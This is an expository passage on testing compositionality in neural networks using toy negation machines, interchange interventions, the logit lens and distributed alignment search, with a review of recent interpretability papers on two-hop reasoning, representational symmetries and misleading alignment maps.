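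The toy machines show that someone can work out a value from a machine's memory even if the machine never computes it. After "not not hot", C's final memory holds a count of 2 and the word "hot". Anyone can work out from this that "not hot" has the value "no", but C never does. To find out whether a machine uses a value, one has to change the value and see whether the output changes.

### Swapping values in the toy machines

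An interchange intervention is a controlled way of doing this. It is part of causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. The tester runs the machine on one input and records an internal value. The tester then runs the machine on a second input, replaces the corresponding value with the recorded one partway through, and lets the machine finish. The meaning map predicts what the answer should then be.

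For example, the main input might be "not not cold", with the new value taken from "not hot". The inner constituent "not cold" has the value "yes", and "not hot" has the value "no". If "no" replaces "yes", the outer "not" should turn that "no" into "yes", so the map predicts that the answer to "not not cold" will change from "no" to "yes".

Machine A does this. Its bit is 0 after "not hot", and 1 after "not cold" in the run on "not not cold". Replacing that 1 with the recorded 0 makes the last flip produce 1, so A answers "yes".

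When Machine B looks up "not not cold", it has no value for "not cold". The only thing to copy is the answer it found in the table for "not hot", which is "no", so B answers "no" and the prediction fails.

Copying C's whole final memory from "not hot" doesn't work either. C then has a count of 1 and the word "hot", and it also answers "no". Copying only the count does give the predicted "yes", because C then has a count of 1 with the word "cold", but the match is a coincidence. With "cold" as the source, whose value is also "no", the map again predicts "yes", but C answers "no" because the copied count is now 0. A still passes, because its bit after "cold" is 0 as well.

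| Machine | Value copied into the run on "not not cold" | Answer with "not hot" as source | Answer with "cold" as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the map | | yes | yes |
| A | The bit | yes | yes |
| B | The answer from the table | no | no |
| C | The count and the word | no | no |
| C | The count only | yes | no |

One swap is therefore weak evidence when there are only two possible answers. The tester needs many pairs of inputs, including pairs in which the swap should change the answer. Otherwise a machine that ignores the copied value would pass too.

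C does pass if the tester uses the block grammar, in which the value of "not not" is the number of "not"s it contains. Replacing the count of 2 with 1 should make C treat "not not cold" as "not cold", and it does. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish the two grammars, even though A and C give the same answer to every phrase, as long as the tester limits which internal signals may count as a constituent's value.

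Not every intervention makes such a specific prediction. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes a method for questions that require several facts. The researchers run a language model normally, and then again with random noise added to the subject of the question. They copy the signal for one word and layer from the noisy run into the normal one and measure

P(correct answer, normal run) − P(correct answer, altered run).

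A large drop in probability shows that the model needed that signal, but not which value the signal carried, because damaging any necessary part would lower the probability. An interchange can show the value because it should lead to a particular new answer.

### Two ways to answer a two-step question

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for intermediate values in pretrained language models. Their 18 tasks all have the form g(f(x)), where f is the first step and g the second, so g isn't a meaning map here. In one task, f gives the antonym of a word and g translates it into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". In another, f gives the director of a film and g the director's birth year, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. Other tasks involve arithmetic, such as adding 10 and doubling the result. The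 model has to infer the task from ten examples in the prompt, which show only the input and the final answer.

The models often failed to combine steps that they could carry out separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick most closely studied a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights. It failed on 20% to 100% of the examples whose steps it could carry out separately, depending on the task. Averaged over four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it didn't improve from 70 billion to 405 billion weights. Models that write out intermediate reasoning did better, with a failure rate of 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

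This is a more direct test of composition than ordinary accuracy, because a model that applied its second step to its first answer would get all these examples right. Some of the failures may happen because the task is unclear, though. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the failure rate fell more steeply as models got larger, and the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights came much closer to combining every pair of steps it could do separately.

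For the examples that the model got right, Khandelwal and Pavlick checked whether the intermediate value f(x) appears inside the model as it computes the answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the signals of an earlier layer and ranks the possible next words as if the network had to answer at that point. The intermediate value scores 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. They used the highest score in any layer to measure how compositional the processing was. They left out six of the tasks because the model had solved fewer than ten usable examples of each.

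In the antonym task, the English antonym nearly always rose to a high rank before the Spanish word did. In the film task, the director hardly ever appeared, and the model seemed to go straight from the film to the year. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first mechanism compositional and the second direct. Similar tasks could differ. Only one of two tasks that add a number and double the result showed clear intermediate values. Across all tasks, most examples fell clearly on one side, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

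The degree of compositional processing accounted for only 22% of the differences in accuracy between tasks, so a correct answer to a two-step question is poor evidence that the model took two steps.

The way the model represents the inputs and outputs did predict which mechanism it used. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding one fixed vector to the embedding of x gives a result close to the output representation of g(f(x)). The better this worked for a task, the less evidence there was of an intermediate value in the model. This relation accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks, and for an average of 66% in four other models. They suggest that training has given the model a single function for some two-step tasks, and that the model composes when it has no such function.

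If this is right, the model's basic units are sometimes larger than the tester's. A person would see two relations in the birth year of a film's director, but the model may represent them as one. Hupkes and colleagues suspected something similar when their networks seemed to process common pairs of string operations as single units.

The evidence for this explanation has some weak points. It comes from only 12 tasks for the main model. When a second decoding technique replaced the logit lens, the relation accounted for just 30% of the variation. A fixed shift may also fit the film task well partly because birth years are similar, so a shift towards a typical year already lands close to the right answer. Even if the director doesn't appear in the ranking, the model may still represent the director in a form that neither technique can decode.

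Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore added a version of the interchange intervention. They ran the model on one word in a task that asks for the word's antonym in German, then copied the signal that seemed to contain the English antonym into a run on a different word in the Spanish version of the task. If the signal contains only the antonym, the model should give the Spanish translation of the copied antonym. On their scale, that answer rose by 0.20 and the original answer fell by 0.95. The German translation of the copied antonym also rose, by 0.24.

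So the copied signal carried the intermediate value, and the second step used it. But the swap was better at removing the old answer than at producing the predicted one, and it also transferred some German. In machine A, by contrast, the bit contains only the value. Effects were smaller in two tasks about products and companies, though still larger for examples with a visible intermediate value than for those without. In the arithmetic tasks, the copied signal mostly transferred the other task's final answer, which suggests that it hadn't isolated an intermediate value.

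A more recent experiment, reported in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), redirected answers more successfully in models that process both images and text. Its questions led from a country through its capital to a third concept. Changing the signals for the country alone could redirect the final answer, but changing the signals for the capital as well produced the intended answer more often in every setting tested. The improvement means that either the first change left traces of the old country or the model also had another route to the old capital.

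### The same value from another context

If the substitution condition holds inside a network, replacing an internal value with a different one should change the answer, but replacing it with the same value from a different context should not. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this.

An eight-layer transformer was trained on invented facts. Each fact links one entity to another by a relation, and two facts make a two-step question if the first ends with the entity where the second begins. The training data included every fact by itself, but its two-step questions used only facts from one group.

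The network eventually answered all new combinations of practised facts correctly. Later in training, it also got better at questions that combined an unpractised first fact with a practised second one. When the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued, even though the network had learned the fact.

With the logit lens, Zhang and colleagues found that the connecting entity was clearly present by layer 5. They replaced its signal with one for the same entity taken from another fact, and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. Early in training it usually didn't, so the network represented the same entity differently depending on which fact had led to it. The swaps began to succeed at about the time the network learned to answer new combinations of practised facts. Swaps with signals from unpractised facts began to succeed later,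 when the network also learned to answer questions that begin with such facts. Random noise in the same place damaged the answers, so the answers did depend on the signal.

This behaviour is what we would expect of a meaning map, since each entity gets one value and the second step uses that value wherever it came from. The network doesn't handle relations this way. When it answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it to the output. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to apply the second relation themselves. They learn to do this for the facts in the practised questions, but the other facts stay stored in the lower layers, too early for the second step to use.

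A meaning map uses the same operation for a relation in every position. This network effectively has two, one in the lower layers and an incomplete one in the upper layers. Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presented as internal signals instead of words, which made the network much better at the questions it had failed. The second was to make the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that the network goes through the same steps twice, as machine A uses the same flip at every "not". The network then learned to answer all four kinds of two-step question.

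## How far behaviour and recordings fix the internal structure

An interchange intervention tests a meaning map only if the tester knows where and in what form a network stores the value of each constituent. The tester can't learn this from the network's answers alone, because networks that give the same answers can store the same values very differently.

The simplest example is a network with two layers of weights and no non-linear step. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁, which gives the hidden signals h. The second layer multiplies h by W₂, so the output is W₂W₁x. Now take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden signals change from h to Qh, but the second layer undoes the change:

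(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁.

Suppose a network represents "hot" as (1, 0) and "cold" as (0, 1), and applies a single "not" by exchanging the two numbers. Transforming this network with the matrix Q, whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1), gives a second network that also computes "not".

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W₁ | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Rows of W₂ | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (−1, 2) and (1, −1) |
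| Hidden signals for "hot" | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Hidden signals for "cold" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output for "hot" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Output for "cold" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The hidden signals for the two words are at right angles in Network 1 and about 18 degrees apart in Network 2. If we copy the first hidden unit's value from the run on "cold" into the run on "hot", Network 2 outputs what it outputs for "cold", because its hidden signals for the two words differ only in that unit. But Network 1 outputs (0, 0), which stands for neither word.

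### Which constraints narrow the choice

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every set of weights that solves a given task in such a two-layer linear network. They compared hidden layers by their similarity matrices, which list the product of the hidden signals for every pair of inputs. Psychologists and neuroscientists use these matrices to compare networks with brains.

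Most solutions put almost no restriction on this matrix. Braun and colleagues found weights that let a network place items correctly in a hierarchy while the items' hidden signals traced the shape of an elephant. Networks with the same hidden signals can also compute different functions. If we keep Network 1's first layer and replace its second with one that passes the signals through unchanged, the hidden layer stays the same but the network stops negating.

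Two kinds of solution do have a fixed similarity matrix, because the training data determine their hidden signals up to a rotation or reflection. The first kind keeps the hidden signals and output weights as small as possible overall, and the second keeps all the weights as small as possible overall. In the hierarchy task, the similarities in the first kind followed the hierarchy, while those in the second also reflected how the inputs happened to be coded.

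According to Braun and colleagues, requiring a network to be robust to noise in its weights narrows the choice of hidden layer to these task-specific solutions, but requiring robustness to input noise or low error on new data does not. In the two small networks, input noise passes through the product W₂W₁, which is the same in both, so it affects their outputs equally. Noise in W₁, however, is multiplied by W₂, and noise in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden signals, so large values in W₂ or in the hidden signals increase the output error. If every weight has a small independent error with variance s², the average squared error of the output is about 4s² in Network 1 and 14s² in Network 2.

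Most networks have a non-linear step after the first layer, which rules out most choices of Q. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied what freedom remains in networks with one hidden layer. They considered a broad class of changes to the weights that leave the output the same for every possible input. All of these changes reduce to three operations on the hidden signals, and their reversals:

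- adding units whose effects on the output are zero or cancel out
- duplicating a unit and dividing its outgoing weights among the copies
- scaling a unit's signal and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate

None of these operations can remove a feature that the function needs, but added units can outweigh it in the similarity matrix. The more spare units a network has, the larger this effect can be.

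Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The four shortest phrases of the small language pose the same problem. Let a be 1 for "hot" and 0 for "cold", and let b be 1 if there is a "not" in front. The answer is "yes" when exactly one of a and b is 1. If r(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise, two hidden units are enough, and there are at least two ways to use them:

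r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1)

r(a − b) + r(b − a)

Both formulas give the right answer for all four phrases. In the first, "hot" and "not cold" produce the same hidden signals, as synonyms should in a network that composes meanings. In the second, "hot" and "not cold" activate different units, while "cold" and "not hot" activate neither. The formulas also give different answers for some other inputs, such as when a and b are both ½, where the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

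When Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit networks on XOR, the solutions likewise fell into two families. These families computed different functions, and their similarity matrices were nearly uncorrelated. In larger networks, the researchers could make the matrices nearly uncorrelated even when the functions were identical, or highly correlated even when the functions differed. As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights makes the matrix unique under certain conditions.

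These results are a serious problem for anyone who infers a network's function from similarities between its hidden signals. They are less of a problem for the claim that a network composes meanings, because Networks 1 and 2 both hold the word's value in their hidden layer and then negate it, and someone who knows Q can translate between them. A good test of composition should therefore allow some recoding of the hidden signals, but its designer then has to specify how much.

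### Two networks that draw the same skull

Other internal differences involve more than a change of encoding, and altering the network reveals them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single image. Such a network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the finished image shows the network's behaviour for every possible input. Each hidden unit's signals can also be displayed as an image, which shows how the network builds up the picture.

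One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people chose images they liked and a program bred variations of them. The search had no fixed target. The program also added units and connections, so later networks could build on patterns in earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained another network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce the error, to draw the same skull.

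The hidden images differed greatly. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because the information behind a single concept is split into disconnected pieces, and "entangled", because features that should be independent affect one another. When they varied the weights, networks with less fractured and entangled representations were far better at varying the underlying concepts in a picture.

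Machine B is an extreme case of fracture because its table encodes negation separately in each of 20 rows, while machine A uses a single flip.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that large models trained in the conventional way are fractured and entangled too, and that this harms their ability to generalise, create and keep learning. For instance, a model might have one mechanism for arithmetic in physics and another for arithmetic in calculus, so improving one wouldn't improve the other.

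The skull is weak evidence for this. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and offer it as an analogy for large models. They don't claim that gradient descent must cause fracture, and they expect evolution towards a single fixed goal to cause it too. They also expect some researchers to question whether fracture matters. The evolved and trained networks differed in their goals, their histories and how their structure arose, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

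Another difficulty is that a network that draws one image never has to handle a new one. But text uses the same word or rule in many contexts, so training on it may favour sharing one mechanism across them. The evidence from the transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained on invented facts is mixed, since it came to share one representation of each entity but kept two mechanisms for the same relation.

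### How many trials a claim needs

Comparing hidden images by eye gives no error rate. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism, and how many trials this takes. Their answer depends on the most similar system for which the claim would be false. Let D\* be the average information per trial that distinguishes the real system from this rival in the best available experiment. If D\* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive, a procedure that is sure to establish the claim eventually, and wrongly asserts it with probability at most α, needs on average at least

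ln(1/α) / D\*

trials. For a 5% error rate, the numerator is about 3.

In the small language, D\* is zero for the claim that a machine works like A if the experimenter sees only inputs and answers, because C always gives the same answers as A. He and colleagues built such a pair from noisy units that are either on or off.

The first system has four units and is recurrent, meaning its signals can travel in loops. At each update, every unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, and the four units do this correctly with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is the state of the same unit two updates later. The other units' starting states don't affect the output, because each reaches it along two paths that cancel. The input reaches it along three paths, only two of which cancel, so it still affects the output.

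The second system is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel in only one direction. Its first unit behaves like a fair coin, and each later unit copies the one before it with a reliability of 0.697. As in the first system, the input is unit 1. The output is unit 3 two updates later.

To check that the two systems behave alike, write the fidelity of a unit with reliability p as 2p − 1. Fidelities multiply along the way from input to output:

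0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155 (recurrent network)

0.394 × 0.394 ≈ 0.155 (chain)

In both systems, the output therefore matches the input about 57.8% of the time. Any experiment that only sets the input and reads the output at this delay has a D\* of zero.

Recording one interior unit after the first update distinguishes the recurrent network from the chain, because unit 2 depends on three units in the recurrent network but only on unit 1 in the chain. He and colleagues report that this recording gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network after about 17 trials, and that recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

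The figure of 17 trials is correct if the recurrent network is the true system, the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, and the experimenter sets the starting states of all four units, using each of the 16 combinations equally often. A trial then yields 0.172 units of evidence on average, and dividing ln 20 by this gives 17.4. If the experimenter set only unit 1 and the other three started at random, the same calculation would give about 57 trials. Both figures are the number of trials at which the average evidence reaches 20 to 1, so a particular experiment may need more or fewer. The odds also compare only two fully specified systems, and ruling out every system without loops would be harder.

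He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin with the same input-output behaviour at any one chosen delay, but the match may not hold at other delays. After four updates, the recurrent network's output still matches the original input about 51.2% of the time. In the chain, new coin tosses have replaced the input by then, so the output matches it half the time. Behaviour alone can therefore distinguish the systems at this longer delay, but reaching the same average odds would take more than 10,000 trials.

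They also trained 30 small recurrent networks on essentially machine A's task, saying whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. All 30 got every answer right. They then copied some of a network's six hidden units from one run into another and checked whether the final answer followed the copied parity (odd or even). For the answer to do so more than 90% of the time, they had to copy at least two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Networks 1 and 2 differ in the same way, since one unit carries the value in Network 2 and both are needed in Network 1.

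This test shows where the network stores the parity, but not how. A network that kept a running count of the 1s, as C counts "not"s, would pass too, because copying the count also copies whether it is odd or even.

Language models with equal accuracy differed in similar ways. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest sufficient set contained two attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between words, in the model with 1.5 billion weights, and three in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion. Across seven models and several tasks, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of a given size was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that no pair of heads was enough took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, because it required ruling out every pair.

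Testing a circuit on a batch of prompts, the usual practice, is less reliable. With 100 prompts, it accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. The certificates limit such chance errors, but they do not show whether the copied signals are a fair choice for the value in question.

### When any algorithm fits

To allow for changes of code like Q, a tester can apply a reversible map to the hidden signals, swap part of the result and then reverse the map. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, trains such a map, usually a linear one, until the network's answers after each swap match those of a proposed algorithm.

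Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden signals in every layer.
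3. In every layer, each possible output has some hidden signals that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps in their order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption almost always holds for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail for some language models in theory, but in practice they seem able to produce every output.

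Machine B shows how the proof can work. B keeps the whole phrase in memory while it searches its table. Suppose it ignores trailing spaces, so that "hot" followed by one space and "hot" followed by two are different memory states that give the same answer. For the earlier swap in "not not cold", machine A's meaning map predicts the answer "yes". We can choose a map that translates the altered state into "hot" followed by one space, and B then answers "yes" as predicted. The map stays reversible because we can give every other altered state its own number of spaces after "hot" or "cold".

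B now passes every swap, although it contains no flip. The map does the composing, much as the readout on whole parse trees supplied all the answers earlier. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* states in causal terms the standard that B fails.

That paper, published in 2025, treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which should let us work out what would happen if things were different. The map gives the right answers about B only because whoever wrote it had already worked them out.

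The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They first used a small network trained to decide, given two pairs of items, whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps fitted the expected algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, while non-linear maps fitted it almost perfectly in all three. The most complex maps reached more than 80% on networks with random weights. One algorithm, which first copies an item unchanged, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the non-linear map was too small.

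The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. A sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm tracks the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet with a non-linear map the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because it assumes a network that solves the task. With a linear map, the algorithm's fit to the largest model improved during training roughly as the model's accuracy did.

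### Restricting the map

One response to that last result is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that networks store the relevant values linearly, and researchers have found some networks that don't. Under this restriction, a network counts as syntactically compositional only if it composes values in a linear code, so a network that composes them in another code will fail the test.

One could restrict the maps further, to rotations. Braun and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since the solutions with the smallest weights differ only by rotations and reflections. But their proof concerns two-layer linear networks, and a trained transformer may be far from any smallest-weight solution.

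Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also produce false positives. They imagine a language model with an extra unit that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. The unit's signal g is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. Another signal, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is positive. For both "the man" and "the woman", n is −1.

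The linear transformation from (g, n) to (g, n − 2g) maps "the man" to (−1, 1). Replacing the first number with the 1 from "the woman" gives (1, 1), and reversing the transformation gives g = 1 and n = 3. The verb becomes plural, as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are", but g affects nothing in the model. The replacement changed n only because of the transformation.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever one direction in the hidden signals separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem for rotations needs stricter conditions. They also found such a map in the language model Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates.

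The model's ordinary behaviour rules out the gender example, since it doesn't write "the woman are". Their second example is harder to dismiss. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this carries a one from the ones column to the tens. Rotations had failed to find the carried digit in the model. The slightly more flexible map found two coordinates that seemed to contain it, and swapping values along one of them changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed both coordinates, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. They could also use the supposed carry signal to change the sum by amounts other than ten.

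The small drop isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Removing a value is still a useful check, because a network that composes the value and uses it should normally perform worse without it.

### New inputs and short maps

Another reply is to test the map on inputs not used to train it. In the experiment with names, Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained only new names. An ordinary set of new sentences didn't expose the problem, because the maps did well on those even when the network had random weights.

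This reply assumes that a real mechanism treats new inputs like old ones, and that the tester can tell which inputs are new in the relevant way. A map could fail on new names because it memorised the old ones, or because the network itself handles the new names differently. Anyone who calls a network syntactically compositional on this basis therefore has to state the range of inputs the claim covers, just as they would when testing the network's answers.

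The remaining reply is to add the length of the map to the length of the explanation and prefer a short total. The map for B is as long as a table of answers, so an explanation that uses it is no shorter than the table. Gauderis and colleagues build this preference into their framework. The reply requires researchers to agree on a language for measuring length and a limit on errors. Earlier researchers faced the same choice between simple and accurate probes and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it.

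A short map can mislead too, as machine C shows. A brief rule can recover the value of the constituent after the first "not" from C's final memory by checking whether the number of remaining "not"s is odd or even. To replace that value with its opposite, the map changes the count by one in the appropriate direction. C then gives the predicted answer after every swap, at every length, although it never computes the constituent's value.

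Banning such rules can make a test reject a machine that does compose. A version of A could store its bit as a random even number for "yes" and a random odd number for "no". It would still compose one "not" at a time, but no linear map could read its values. A test that allows only linear maps therefore rejects this machine along with C, and adding the odd-or-even rule makes the test accept both.

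An earlier recording distinguishes A from C. C reads from left to right, so after the two "not"s in "not not cold" its memory contains a 2 and no word. No map can recover the value of "not cold" from that memory, because C hasn't yet read "cold". This version of A reads from right to left and has the value in memory before it reaches the first "not". A transformer usually receives the whole phrase at once, so information about every word may already be in its early layers, and the timing of a recording helps much less.
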